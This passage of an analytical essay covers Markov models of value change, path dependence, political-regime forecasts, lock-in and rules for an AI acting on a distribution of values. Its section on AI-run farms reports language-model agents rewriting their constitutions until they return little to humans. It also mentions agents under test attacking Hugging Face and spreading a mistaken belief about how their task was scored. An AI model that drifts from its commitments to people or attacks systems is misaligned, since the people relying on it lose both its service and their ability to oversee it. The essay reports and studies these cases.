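With ε at 1% and *a* at 2, people in an ambitious group make a mistake 0.01% of the time. The chance of leaving ambition is then of order 10^−16 per period and the chance of leaving caution is of order 10^−12, so the odds favor ambition over caution by about 10,000 to 1. When *a* is exactly 1.5, the designer of the noise can get any mixture of the two by multiplying the lower mistake rate by a constant. With a factor of about 0.73, for example, ambition's long-run weight approaches 70% as mistakes become rarer.

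Bergin and Lipman prove this in general. For any process with finitely many states, any stationary distribution it has without mistakes, and almost any account of what mistakes do, there are arbitrarily small error rates that produce a long-run distribution arbitrarily close to the chosen one. Rare mistakes therefore narrow down the possible long-run distributions only if something limits how the frequency of mistakes varies from state to state. Even without such a limit, rare mistakes can't give lasting weight to a state that people would abandon if they made no mistakes, so the objection concerns the choice among stable outcomes.

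The theorem relies on some error rates shrinking much faster than others. If people in an ambitious group make mistakes half as often as people in a cautious one, however small both rates become, caution remains the only stochastically stable convention. When the cautious group's error rate is 1%, halving the ambitious group's rate lowers the odds in favor of caution from 13,000:1 to about 820:1.

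Such constant factors matter a lot when noise isn't tiny. In the three-state example, raising the chance that an impartial person starts to doubt from 0.02 to 0.10 cuts the long-run share of impartiality from 0.78 to 0.42 and makes loyalty the most common state, even though the most likely steps don't change.

### Can anything restore the prediction?

One reply is to explain where mistakes come from. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, let players influence how often they make mistakes. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) describes an earlier version of their model, in which players weigh the payoff they would lose through a mistake against the effort of avoiding it (the control cost). Players make fewer mistakes in the risk-dominant convention, which supports the original prediction. The article attributes this result to the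 players' attention to payoff losses, not to the control costs.

In the game above, a person who makes a mistake loses 8 − 4 = 4 per partner in an ambitious group and 6 − 0 = 6 in a cautious one. If people take more care to avoid larger losses, they will make fewer mistakes when the group is cautious, which favors caution. Bergin and Lipman's example assumed instead that people experiment less when they are already doing well, which favors ambition. The two assumptions differ about psychology, and the same difference matters for reflection. Some people may question their values mainly when life is going badly, others when they have little to lose by it. These habits could lead two populations with the same arguments and the same stable outlooks to opposite long-run results.

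Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, restore the prediction in another way, for populations in which people interact only with their neighbors. For any given pattern of state-dependent mistakes, they find a population size above which only the risk-dominant convention is selected.

In a ring where each person plays with their two neighbors, for example, one cautious neighbor is 50%, which is enough to make caution the better choice. If two adjacent people in an ambitious ring switch to caution by mistake at the same time, they keep each other cautious, their other neighbors join them, and caution spreads around the ring without further mistakes. Ending caution takes at least as many mistakes as there are people, because even one remaining cautious person makes caution the better choice for both neighbors. So if the error rate in an ambitious ring is ε^a,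 caution wins whenever the ring has more than 2*a* members.

Conventions also change sooner when people respond only to their neighbors. In a ring of 100 people with a 1% error rate, some adjacent pair makes a simultaneous mistake that can start a change of convention about once every hundred periods. If everyone instead responds to the whole group, the same change takes over 10^52 periods. How quickly the influence of a population's starting values fades may therefore depend more on who responds to whom than on how often people make mistakes.

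Neither reply works if the error rates depend on history. Bergin and Lipman mention a result of Lawrence Blume's in which the error rate in a state falls quickly with the number of earlier visits, because people who know a state well experiment less there. Many different long-run outcomes are again possible. The process is also no longer Markov on the original states, since the next step depends on past visits.

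### Farms run by AI agents

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) applies the same mathematics to groups of AI agents whose written principles change over time. He imagines an economy in which AI agents make most decisions about resources, and asks whether they would keep providing for humans. Each agent has a *constitution*, a short list of principles it consults for every choice.

The agents run farms that grow either barley or hops. A barley farm and a hops farm that agree to trade can make beer, and each agent divides its beer between giving it to humans and expanding its own farm. In every round some farms die, and the surviving farms fill the vacant places with probability proportional to what they invested in expansion. A new farm inherits its parent's constitution, so constitutions that require more generosity to humans spread more slowly.

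Agents can see a partner's constitution before agreeing to trade, which lets them refuse to deal with farms that give humans nothing. For the mathematical analysis, Chassang replaces the constitutions with a few types:

- *Selfish* farms keep all their beer and trade with anyone.
- *Altruists* share with humans and trade with anyone.
- *Altruistic enforcers* share, and trade only with farms that share.
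- *Norm enforcers* share, and trade only with farms that follow all the same rules, including the rule about whom to trade with.

He first considers a very large population in which the share of each type grows or shrinks smoothly, and asks whether the population would recover from a small invasion by another type. Altruists don't recover, because selfish farms trade just as much and invest more. Altruistic enforcers fail less directly. A farm that keeps sharing but drops its trading rule loses nothing, since no other farm checks for that rule. Once enough farms have dropped it, selfish ones can trade freely. Adding a rule against trading with farms that lack the first rule leaves the same problem, because no farm enforces the newest rule.

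Norm enforcers do recover, because they refuse to trade with any farm that has dropped any part of the code. If they share half of their beer, they grow faster than selfish farms only when they make up more than two thirds of the population. An all-selfish population is also stable, and in this analysis its basin of attraction is twice as large.

### Norm enforcers under repeated mutation

Chassang then uses the method of stochastic stability. He keeps the population finite, replaces one farm at a time, and lets farms occasionally switch between the norm-enforcing and selfish types, with equal probability in each direction. A single mutant can now take over the population, although it will usually die out. As switches become rarer, the population spends almost all its time entirely in one type or the other, and the share of time it spends in each depends on how often a lone mutant takes over.

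In a population of ten farms where norm enforcers share half their beer, Chassang's formulas give a lone selfish farm a 2.6% chance of taking over. A lone norm enforcer among nine selfish farms has a 1 in 19,683 chance, because at first no other farm will trade on its terms. The long-run odds are therefore 512 to 1 in favor of selfishness, and they double with every farm added. Chassang concludes that norm enforcers are not stochastically stable in large populations, even though they resist any small invasion.

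This suggested a more flexible type, *pragmatic norm enforcers*, which trade with everybody and share nothing when they are in a minority. Once they reach half the population, they trade only with each other, and when their majority is large enough they also share with humans. Chassang proves that, with suitable thresholds, they have at least half of the long-run weight against selfish farms in a population of any size. They invest at least as much per farm as selfish farms at every population share, so they never have to grow from a disadvantage.

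The thresholds in his numerical work are 50% for selective trade, 85% for the start of sharing and 95% for sharing half. With these thresholds and ten farms, the pragmatic type has about 99% of the long-run weight and ordinary norm enforcers have 0.2%. When he includes a third type, the unconditional altruist, the pragmatic type still does much better than the others.

The 99% depends on the assumption that principles are as easy to recover as to lose. Chassang thinks this is probably too optimistic, since there are many ways to weaken a principle and few to rediscover it. If farms switched to selfishness ten times as often as away from it, the pragmatic share would fall to about 90%, and if they did so a hundred times as often, it would fall to about 49%. A constant factor in the noise has this much effect because leaving either convention takes just one successful mutant. In the group of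 nine, where leaving takes four or six mistakes depending on the convention, a factor of ten would eventually make no difference.

The pragmatic type also survives by dropping its commitment whenever keeping it would lower its payoff. Chassang sees this as a way to preserve the principle through bad times. The long-run weights don't show whether a person would accept that trade-off on reflection.

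### What happened in the simulations

Chassang also ran the game with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making every decision. He ran ten simulations for each starting constitution, each with 100 farms and 100 rounds. All farms began with the same principles, including a commitment to return at least half of their beer to humans. In each round, 40 farms were replaced by new ones that copied a successful farm's constitution.

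Each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of the ten possible principles in its constitution from scratch, using only what had happened to the farm in that round. The model then revised the whole constitution, with instructions to preserve existing information and add useful observations, such as which seeds gave the best harvest.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer going to humans | Beer going to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
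|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades that total production fell. The 60-unit difference is well within chance. The pragmatic constitution delivered about a quarter more beer than either, with p-values around 5%. With only ten runs, this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

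No constitution kept its original standard. Over rounds 80 to 100, the share going to humans averaged about 6% in the altruist, altruistic enforcer and norm enforcer simulations. The share in the pragmatic simulations also declined, but stayed above that of the other enforcers throughout. Farms rarely became openly selfish. Their principles about humans weakened, became conditional or were replaced by advice about seeds and growth. Farms kept enforcing by refusing to trade after much of the sharing they had enforced was gone.

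Three different starting constitutions ended near the same 6%, which is some evidence that the effect of the starting constitution fades. But the runs stopped after 100 rounds and none began with selfish farms, so this isn't evidence of a stationary distribution. The long-run figure could be higher than 6% if sharing sometimes reappeared in a selfish population and spread, or lower if the decline was unfinished.

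Selection may not be the main reason for the decline either. A given principle had a 2.5% chance of being rewritten each round. If rewriting never restored it and all farms were equally successful, only about 8% of lines of descent would still have it after 100 rounds. Rare takeovers by a selfish mutant would be much too slow to explain the decline, since Chassang's formula gives a lone selfish farm about a 1 in 425 million chance of taking over 50 norm enforcers. Norm enforcers lose out in both his theory and his simulations, but the theory assumes that mutations are rare, while the simulations made them frequent to save money. Simulations that replaced farms at random, regardless of investment, would show how much of the loss comes from rewriting alone.

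The pragmatic constitution in the simulations also differs from the type in the theorem. Its agents returned half their beer if their trading partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise, so they always planned to return something. They learned the average share that humans received in the previous round, and relaxed their trading rules when that share was below 40%. The constitution's success therefore supports the general idea of adjusting enforcement to circumstances more than it supports the theorem.

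The main ranking held up with other models. In ten runs per constitution with the open model Qwen3-8B, humans received 17%, 25%, 27% and 34% of the beer, in the same order as in the table. The pragmatic constitution also came first in single runs with gpt-5-mini, but in one of two versions norm enforcers did worse than altruistic enforcers (26% against 28.5%).

Chassang lists further limits. Agents in his game can read each other's constitutions, whereas real agents might not act on the principles they display. Refusing to trade works only while production depends on many separate agents, so a few large, self-sufficient producers could ignore everyone else. Real agents may also pass on ideas without copying themselves. He finds signs of this in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents shared a message board, and one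 that joined about ten hours in accepted an earlier agent's mistaken belief about how their task was scored. An idea can spread this way without making the agents that hold it more successful, so its long-run weight would depend on how persuasive it is to other agents.

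## Pólya's urn and the history of political regimes

An idea can also spread because it is already common. The standard model of this kind of growth is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with a new ball of the same color. Pólya intended the model partly to describe the spread of infectious disease (Pemantle 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). Chance enters at every step, as in the conventions with constant noise, but in the urn the effect of the first draw never fades.

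### Why the first draw keeps its effect

The chances for the first three draws show how the urn behaves.

| Red draws out of three | Possible orders | Chance of each order | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After any number of draws, every possible number of red draws is equally likely. After 100 draws, for example, the urn holds 102 balls, and the number of red ones is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 101. In any single run, the share of red balls approaches a limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

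If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black. The next draw is red with probability 2/3, which raises the red share to 3/4. Otherwise the share falls to 2/4. The expected share is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3, the same as before the draw. *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) builds its analysis on this property. Since no draw changes the expected share, the expected long-run share is 2/3 after a red first draw and 1/3 after a black one. The first draw doesn't decide the result, though, because black still ends up with the majority one time in four after a red first draw.

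Someone who learns only that the fiftieth draw was red should expect a long-run red share of 2/3, the same as if they had learned only that the first draw was red. This is because, as Pemantle shows, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many red draws it contains and not on their order. A red fiftieth draw is mainly a sign that the urn already contained a lot of red. Forcing a draw to be red has far more effect early on. Forcing the first draw would raise the expected long-run share from 50% to 67%, while forcing the fiftieth would raise it only to about 51%.

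The urn has no stationary distribution. Its state is the numbers of red and black balls, because the effect of one more ball on the share depends on the total. A stationary distribution over these states would have a smallest total number of balls with positive probability. But each draw adds a ball, so after one draw that total would have probability zero, and the distribution would have changed.

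This growth alone does not preserve the effect of the first draw. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) describes an urn that gains a ball of the opposite color at each draw. It grows just as fast and has no stationary distribution either, but its red share approaches 1/2 in every run. In an example from Pemantle's survey, the urn gains 1,000 balls of the drawn color and one of the other, and its red share still approaches 1/2. But the urn must become more than 10^150 times as large to halve the expected distance from 1/2, so in practice the early draws would decide the share permanently.

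Pemantle also explains that, once we know the share on which a run of Pólya's urn settles, the draws behave like independent tosses of a coin with that bias. The urn therefore gives every sequence of draws the same probability as a coin whose bias was picked at random before the first toss. Early accidents produce the urn's long-run share, whereas the coin's is fixed in advance and the tosses only reveal it. We can't tell the two processes apart from the draws, however many we record. Likewise, someone who keeps being persuaded by arguments for one side might have a fixed temperament, or might find each argument more convincing because of the ones before it.

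### Lock-in and path dependence

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) uses a related model to explain how accidents can settle which technology people use. Two technologies, A and B, improve as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive in random order, and half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Once one technology has a large enough lead, even buyers who naturally prefer the other choose it.

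Suppose B's natural supporters switch to A once A leads by three buyers, and A's supporters switch to B once B leads by seven. Until then, each new buyer is equally likely to move the lead one step in either direction, like the gambler's fair coin tosses. A therefore captures the market with probability 7/10, and one product captures it after 21 buyers on average. A's probability rises to 8/10 if the first buyer prefers A and falls to 6/10 if the first buyer prefers B.

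After that, everyone buys the leading technology and its advantage only grows. Arthur notes that a small subsidy can no longer change the result and that the winning technology may be the worse one. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can strengthen lock-in.

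If technologies instead become less attractive as more people use them, buyers switch to whichever is behind and each technology keeps half the market. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this version as a Markov chain. In the long run, the share of time the chain spends at each size of lead doesn't depend on where it starts. But the probability of being at a given lead keeps alternating from one step to the next, as the frog's probabilities do when both of its coins always land heads.

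David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defines a path-dependent process as one that is not ergodic. The absorbing version of the three-state example is therefore path-dependent. A process with a single absorbing state is not path-dependent, and David calls it "pre-destined". He also objects to critics who confuse path dependence with chaos, in which a tiny difference at the start changes the outcome without any randomness.

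Page distinguishes two things people often mean by "history matters". A process is *outcome-dependent* if what happens in one period depends on earlier periods. It is *equilibrium-dependent* if the long-run distribution also depends on them. One of his examples, from John Ferejohn, is early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat depended on who had held it before, but in the long run each man held it about equally often.

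Page argues that anyone who wants to show that history matters in the long run has to show that one of the conditions of the convergence theorem fails. He warns that proving some states can never be reached from others is harder than it sounds, because it means ruling out every route, however unlikely.

A process can reinforce itself and still reach the same outcome whatever its history. In another of Page's urns, drawing either color makes that color more likely next time, but the effect is much stronger for brown, so every run ends with almost all the balls brown.

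### A Markov model of political regimes

In a 1989 essay and a 1992 book, Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy might become the universal form of government, which he called the "end of history". Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, tested this idea by treating a country's form of government as the state of a Markov process and calculating the stationary distribution. The data came from the Polity project, which scores each country every year from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy) according to how leaders gain office, who can compete for power and what limits leaders face. They cover 193 countries from 1800 to 2018, with an average of 89 years per country and about 17,000 yearly observations in total.

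For each of the 21 possible scores, Klimm counted how often countries with that score had each score a year later. Many changes never occur in the data, so dividing the counts by their totals would give those changes a probability of zero. Klimm therefore added one imaginary observation for each starting score, divided evenly among the 21 possible next scores. If countries had spent 1,000 years at some score without jumping to a particular other score, the estimated chance of that jump would be about 1 in 21,000 per year. Every score can then lead to every other, which guarantees a unique stationary distribution.

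| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Long-run share of full democracies (score of +10) | 46% |
| Long-run share of partial democracies (scores from 1 to 9) | 26% |
| Long-run share of autocracies (scores of 0 or below) | 28% |
| Median time before a full democracy becomes an autocracy | 244 years |
| Median time before a full autocracy becomes a democracy | 69 years |
| Time until the shares are within 1% of their long-run values | about 400 years |

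In the long run, countries keep changing regimes, but democracies fail as often as new ones form. The share of autocracies is expected to rise to 34% by 2063 before it falls, because many countries in 2018 were partial democracies, which are more likely to become autocracies than full democracies in the near term.

Klimm found no statistical evidence for a future in which every country is a full democracy. The results agree with Fukuyama that full democracy is the most durable type of government and the most common in the long run.

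Because of the imaginary observations, every score has a positive long-run share whatever the data contain, so the method could never have predicted a world with only one type of government. The data still affect the size of those shares, and a 99% share for democracy would have supported Fukuyama for most purposes. When Klimm repeated the calculation without the imaginary observations, the share of full democracies rose by only about 2.5%. If no country had ever left full democracy, that version would have made it an absorbing state. So the finding that democracies don't take over comes mainly from countries that stopped being full democracies.

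Klimm gives no margin of error for the long-run shares, and the paper's conclusion gives 49% and 26% for full democracies and autocracies, while its results give 46% and 28%. The checks on the method give some idea of the uncertainty. Using only data from after 1850, 1900 or 1950 left the share of full democracies near 50%, and removing the post-Soviet states gave 47%. Klimm also changed the scores of twelve countries to +10 from 2011 onward, as if the Arab Spring had succeeded. This altered fewer than 100 yearly observations, about 0.6% of the data, and raised the long-run share of full democracies from 46% to 51%. Klimm considers the change moderate, but it means that a single wave of revolutions moves a forecast for the next several centuries by five percentage points.

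A made-up example shows why such estimates are fragile. Suppose there were ten collapses in 4,000 country-years of democracy, and autocracies become democracies at a rate of 1% per year. Democracies then collapse at a rate of 0.25% per year, and their long-run share is 80%. There could easily have been seven or thirteen collapses by chance, which would have made the share about 85% or 75%. Collapses in different countries often share a cause, as in the 1930s, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

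### What the forecast assumes

The convergence theorem requires fixed transition probabilities, and for political regimes they would have to stay fixed for about 400 years, almost twice as long as the record. Klimm doubts that the past two centuries are typical. They were unusually good for democracy, probably because incomes rose so much, so the estimates probably exaggerate the chances of becoming more democratic. If prosperity affects those chances, the long-run outcome depends on future economic growth, which the model doesn't include. Among voters, the transition probabilities changed within months during the 1992 election.

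The model also gives every country the same transition table. When Klimm estimated separate tables, Europe, the Americas and Oceania had the largest long-run shares of full democracies, while Asia and Africa had the largest shares of autocracies. Tables for single countries with at least 150 years of data differed even more, with a largely democratic long run for Switzerland and New Zealand and a largely autocratic one for Iran and China. If these differences are permanent, a country's long-run prospects depend on which country it is, just as a voter's depended on party in the 1992 panel.

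But the differences between countries may not be permanent. Switzerland may always have had conditions that favored democracy, like a biased coin, or early democratic success may have made later success more likely, as in Pólya's urn. We have only one history of each country from which to judge. Using a separate table for each country assumes that all the differences are permanent, while using one table for all countries assumes they are luck that will eventually wear off.

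Klimm tested whether a country's earlier scores help to predict its next one, and found that a model using only the current score described the data best. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a table based on the last two scores has 8,820 free probabilities, compared with 420 for the current score alone, and the tests penalize every additional one. With about 17,000 observations, most of which record no change, the tests would detect only very strong effects of the past. If a century-old democracy is safer than a five-year-old one, for example, the model's state should include the regime's age.

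### Shares without speeds

Böttcher and Gersbach (2020), in *The Great Divide*, fitted separate Markov models to the political ideology of Americans who lean Democratic and Americans who lean Republican, using Pew Research Center surveys conducted between 1994 and 2017. In each model, a person holds one of 20 positions between very liberal and strongly conservative, and can move only to a neighboring position.

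As in the three-state example, balancing the flows between neighboring positions gives the long-run shares. Böttcher and Gersbach assumed that the 1994 survey showed the stationary distribution and chose transition probabilities to match it. For each later survey, they changed only one number per party, which multiplies the odds between each pair of neighboring positions by the same factor.

They call this number "initiative impact" and interpret it as the pull of ideas from politicians, movements and interest groups. In their illustration with 21 positions, the factor is 1.13, which compounds over 20 steps to about 11.5 between the two ends of the spectrum. It moves each party's average about 0.2 toward its own side on a scale from −1 to 1.

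The two numbers reproduced the later surveys quite well. The Democratic number rose substantially. The Republican number was below 1 in 1999 and 2004, indicating a move toward the center, and rose above 1 after 2011. Böttcher and Gersbach concluded that strong left-leaning initiatives in the Democratic party were the main cause of growing polarization.

The surveys can't establish that cause. If conservative Democrats had started to call themselves Republicans, the Democratic average would have moved left without anyone changing their views. The model would have treated this as a stronger Democratic initiative, because its two groups never exchange members. Older people dying and younger people replacing them could have a similar effect.

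The long-run shares also can't be used to estimate the speed of the process, because slowing every transition equally would leave them unchanged. Böttcher and Gersbach recognize that the shares determine only ratios of probabilities. They choose among the possible tables by assuming that people with extreme views move less often than people near the center. They also treat each survey as if people had already settled into a new stationary distribution, which might not be true if opinions change slowly. Klimm could estimate speeds because the data follow the same countries from year to year. Estimating them for values would require repeated interviews with the same people, like those before and after the 1992 election.

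### Lock-in that has not happened yet

An accurate historical record can still omit the event that determines the long run. Suppose that any country has a 1 in 6,000 chance per year of acquiring a government that can never fall. Klimm's 17,000 observations would have about a 6% chance of containing no such event. Over the next 400 years, only about 6% of countries would become locked in, so the forecast would still look reasonable. After 10,000 years, about 81% would be locked in. Eventually all of them would be, so the true long-run distribution would contain only permanent governments, whatever the estimated table implied.

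The record might even include such an event without anyone noticing, just as we can't tell from two interviews which voters will never change their minds.

The possibility has received attention because of AI. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the work humans can) would make very long-lasting lock-in technically feasible. Computers can store a detailed description of some values and correct copying errors. Institutions run by such AI systems could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this would be possible, not that anyone will do it.

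To have an even chance of surviving for a million years, an institution must have an annual chance of collapse below about 1 in 1.4 million. In Klimm's model, a full democracy takes 337 years on average to become an autocracy, an annual chance of roughly 1 in 340, so the institution would have to be about 4,000 times as durable. Past governments are poor evidence that this is impossible, since they depended on rulers who died and on successors who disagreed with them. But Page's warning about unlikely routes also applies to the argument. Rivals, disasters or a badly written description of the values might provide a way out, and even a very small annual chance matters over a million years.

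Lock-in can also change which values prevail. In the three-state example of loyalty, indecision and impartiality, suppose that a person's current state has a fixed chance of becoming permanent at each step. Without lock-in, the long-run probability of impartiality is 78% from any starting state. The next table gives the probability that the permanent state is impartiality.

| Chance of lock-in per step | Starting from loyalty | Starting from impartiality |
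|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 93% |
| 1% | 61% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 76% | 79% |

If lock-in is rare compared with the relaxation time of 26 steps, the values it fixes are close to a random draw from the stationary distribution. If it comes early, it mostly preserves the starting values. The same process of reflection can therefore end with very different values depending on when someone becomes able to stop it.

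The chance of lock-in may also differ between value states, because some outlooks encourage people to entrench them while others encourage people to keep questioning. If lock-in were rare but ten times as likely in the loyal state as in the other two, about 70% of people would end up permanently loyal, although a person who never became locked in would spend only 19% of the time in that state.

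## Acting on a distribution of values

Lock-in decides which values prevail by stopping reflection. Even if nobody stops it, and an AI knows the exact long-run shares in the three-state example (0.19 for loyalty, 0.03 for indecision and 0.78 for impartiality), the AI still needs a rule for turning those shares into one decision.

Suppose the AI manages a fund for the person in the example. It can spend the money on the person's town, on the neediest people anywhere in the world, or on a mixed program, such as a local hospital that also trains nurses from poor countries. The next table gives invented ratings. In each state, the person gives 10 to their favorite option and 0 to both their least favorite option and leaving the money unspent. If the AI divides the fund, the rating is the average of the options' ratings, weighted by the share each receives.

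| State | Long-run share | Town | World | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 0.19 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Undecided | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Impartial | 0.78 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

### Drawing one state or following the largest

The AI could draw one state at random, with the long-run shares as probabilities, and do what the person would want in that state. It would fund the world with probability 0.78, the town with probability 0.19 and the mixed program with probability 0.03. The AI needs to know only the person's favorite option in each state, so it never has to compare how much a loyal person cares with how much an impartial one does.

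A draw can miss an agreement that would suit everyone better. Before the draw, a loyal person can expect a rating of about 2.1 and an impartial one about 8.0. If the AI gave half of the fund to the mixed program and half to the world, their ratings would be 4 and 8.5, and an undecided person would gain too. A draw is also dangerous if a state with a small share would lead to something terrible. Cederborg raised this objection to the lottery in Bostrom's parliamentary model.

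If the AI drew again from the distribution at every step, it would change its plan at about 35% of steps, although the person changes state at only 5% of them. To be as steady as the person, the AI would have to simulate a single run of their reflection and follow it, which requires the whole transition table and not just the shares.

Following the largest share is steadier, and the AI needs to know only which share is largest. In this example, it would spend everything on the world. But the choice would flip to the town if more than about 8% of impartial people began to doubt at each step, instead of 2%. The choice also depends on how the modeler divides up the states. Suppose impartial people come in five equally common varieties, which disagree about, for example, animals and future generations. Each variety then has a share of about 0.16, and loyalty becomes the largest state although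 nobody's reflection has changed.

### Weighting the verdicts

The AI could instead multiply each rating by the state's share and add up the results. The town then scores 1.9, the mixed program 7.3 and the world 7.8, so the world wins narrowly. Dividing impartiality into varieties doesn't change these totals as long as the varieties give the same ratings.

This rule requires a common scale of value. The mixed program would win if loyal people cared 1.4 times as much about this choice as their ratings indicate, and the town would win if they cared 16 times as much. The transition table doesn't determine the right factor. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 10 is a convention, and it treats a person who hardly cares about the outcome like one who cares a great deal.

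*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), an essay on what values to give a powerful AI, starts from the same rule but uses degrees of belief in moral theories as the weights. It warns that some scales can let fanatics determine the choice. Suppose each state has 1,000 points to distribute over 1,000 possible plans, and most states spread them evenly. A state with a 1% share that puts all its points on one plan adds 10 points to that plan's average. The other plans average about 1, so that state determines the choice. The essay suggests a penalty for theories that are complicated or that concentrate their value like this. If the weights are long-run shares, such a penalty would replace the weights that reflection produced with the designer's own.

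Another objection in the essay is that an average treats gains and losses alike, so a moral change with a 51% chance of great good and a 49% chance of widespread torture could pass the test. One remedy discussed there is to average the logarithms of the ratings, which makes low ratings count for more. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so in the example the AI could no longer spend everything on the town or on the world. The best division would be 73% for the mixed program and 27% for the world, which a loyal person rates at 5.8 and an impartial one at 7.8.

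### Bargaining

In a moral parliament, delegates for each value state negotiate, with influence in proportion to their state's share. John Nash introduced a standard way to predict the deal they reach. Each side's gain over having no deal is raised to the power of that side's share, and the predicted deal is the one with the largest product of the results. The delegates don't need a common scale, so making every loyal rating 20 times as large would not change the deal.

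What happens without a deal matters a great deal, however.

| If the delegates fail to agree | Share of the fund for the mixed program | Share for the world |
|---|---|---|
| The money stays unspent | 73% | 27% |
| The AI draws a state at random | 34% | 66% |
| The majority decides | 0% | 100% |

The first row matches the division from the logarithms. In the last row, the impartial delegates already have everything they want, so they concede nothing. An engineer who chose this rule to avoid comparing strengths of feeling would still have to choose the fallback, and that choice can matter as much as the shares.

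Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the same point about bargaining between groups in the far future. The essay is fairly optimistic about deals between people who want different things. If most people want an ordinary utopia and a few want to maximize total wellbeing, the first group could take the Milky Way and the second all other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they value. Deals are harder between people who want similar things in incompatible forms, such as worshippers of two different gods. In the fund example, the mixed program is valuable because loyal people care where the money goes and impartial people mostly don't.

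Bargaining also invites threats. In one of Forethought's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Even if few people carried out such threats, the damage could outweigh the gains from trade on any moral view that gives great weight to suffering. A designer could program simulated delegates never to threaten each other, but would then have to define what counts as a threat.

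### Acting only on near-unanimity

An AI could also act only when people in states with nearly all of the weight approve. This requires a yes or no for each state, a threshold, and a default for when approval falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 95%, loyal people can block any plan, since the other two states together have only 81% of the weight. At 80%, they can't block a plan that people in both other states accept. At 75%, impartial people decide alone. The mixed program passes at any threshold, because everyone prefers it to leaving the money unspent.

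Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proposed the strictest version. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it is at least as good as the AI doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among such policies, the AI would choose one that no other policy improves on for some of these preferences without being worse for others. Neither condition depends on how probable each set of preferences is.

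Requiring every possible self to approve protects all of them, but in several of the examples the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. In an ergodic process where chance can lead to any outlook, however strange, the rule would give a veto even to an outlook that occurs once in a billion steps. Setting the threshold below 100% avoids this but leaves rare selves unprotected, including any that are right. *Maximum Entropy Morality* raises the same worry about vetoes and suggests a limited "veto budget". Yudkowsky's rule of keeping good options open requires less agreement, because it restricts what the AI may rule out and doesn't require everyone to approve each plan.

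### What the shares are shares of

The figure 0.78 is the share of steps that a person would spend being impartial, but all of these rules except the strictest version of unanimity treat it as a measure of how much impartiality should count. If someone were in a bad mood 78% of the time, that would not be a reason to trust the judgments they make in bad moods.

The long-run shares would be evidence about what is right if reflection tended to lead people toward moral truth and keep them there. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series that includes Forethought's essay, objects that the series assumes without argument that people would reach correct moral views by reflecting. Forethought expects that the true morality, if there is one, would strike most people as strange or even alien. People might then avoid learning it, or learn it and not act on it. In a table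 of transition probabilities, they would rarely enter the state with the true values, or would soon leave it, so its long-run share would understate the case for it.

A better argument for the shares doesn't depend on moral truth. Suppose two people reflect by the same table, but one starts out loyal and the other impartial only because they grew up in different places, which neither chose. An AI that served their starting values would make that accident permanent, while one that served the long-run shares would treat them alike, because their shares are the same. The shares also give weight to every outlook a person might come to hold, not just the current one.

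One reply is that this replaces one accident with another, since the shares depend on the small chances of starting to doubt. Another is that proportional shares may not be fair, because they favor outlooks that forbid questions. Giving each possible self an equal say might be fairer, and in the fund example the mixed program would then win, with an average rating of 8.3 against 3.3 for either alternative. But the result of that rule depends on how many states the modeler distinguishes. Finally, a loyal person may think it unfair for an AI to give most of the weight to an outlook they reject, just because chance would eventually have led them to it.

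### Whether reflection converges

The argument from upbringing requires everyone to reflect by the same table. This is a strong form of convergence, since people would still disagree at any given moment but would all have the same long-run probabilities. Forethought doubts that people would converge even under good conditions, and its essay describes reflection as an at least partly random walk through the space of moral views. People who walk ten meters from the same spot are still close together, but after a hundred miles even slight differences in direction leave them far apart. Present agreement about health or prosperity is therefore weak evidence that people would converge, because hardly anyone has reflected for long. A walk like this has a stationary distribution only if something pulls people back.

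Forethought's main argument concerns people who think that value depends on what they would want after ideal reflection. Even two people who agreed that only pleasant experience matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brains or machines produce them most efficiently. They could also differ about how to reflect, such as how much weight to give simple principles over intuitions, or how far they are willing to move from their present views. Differences in how people reflect give them different transition tables and so different long-run shares. An AI serving a whole population would need a further rule to combine those shares.

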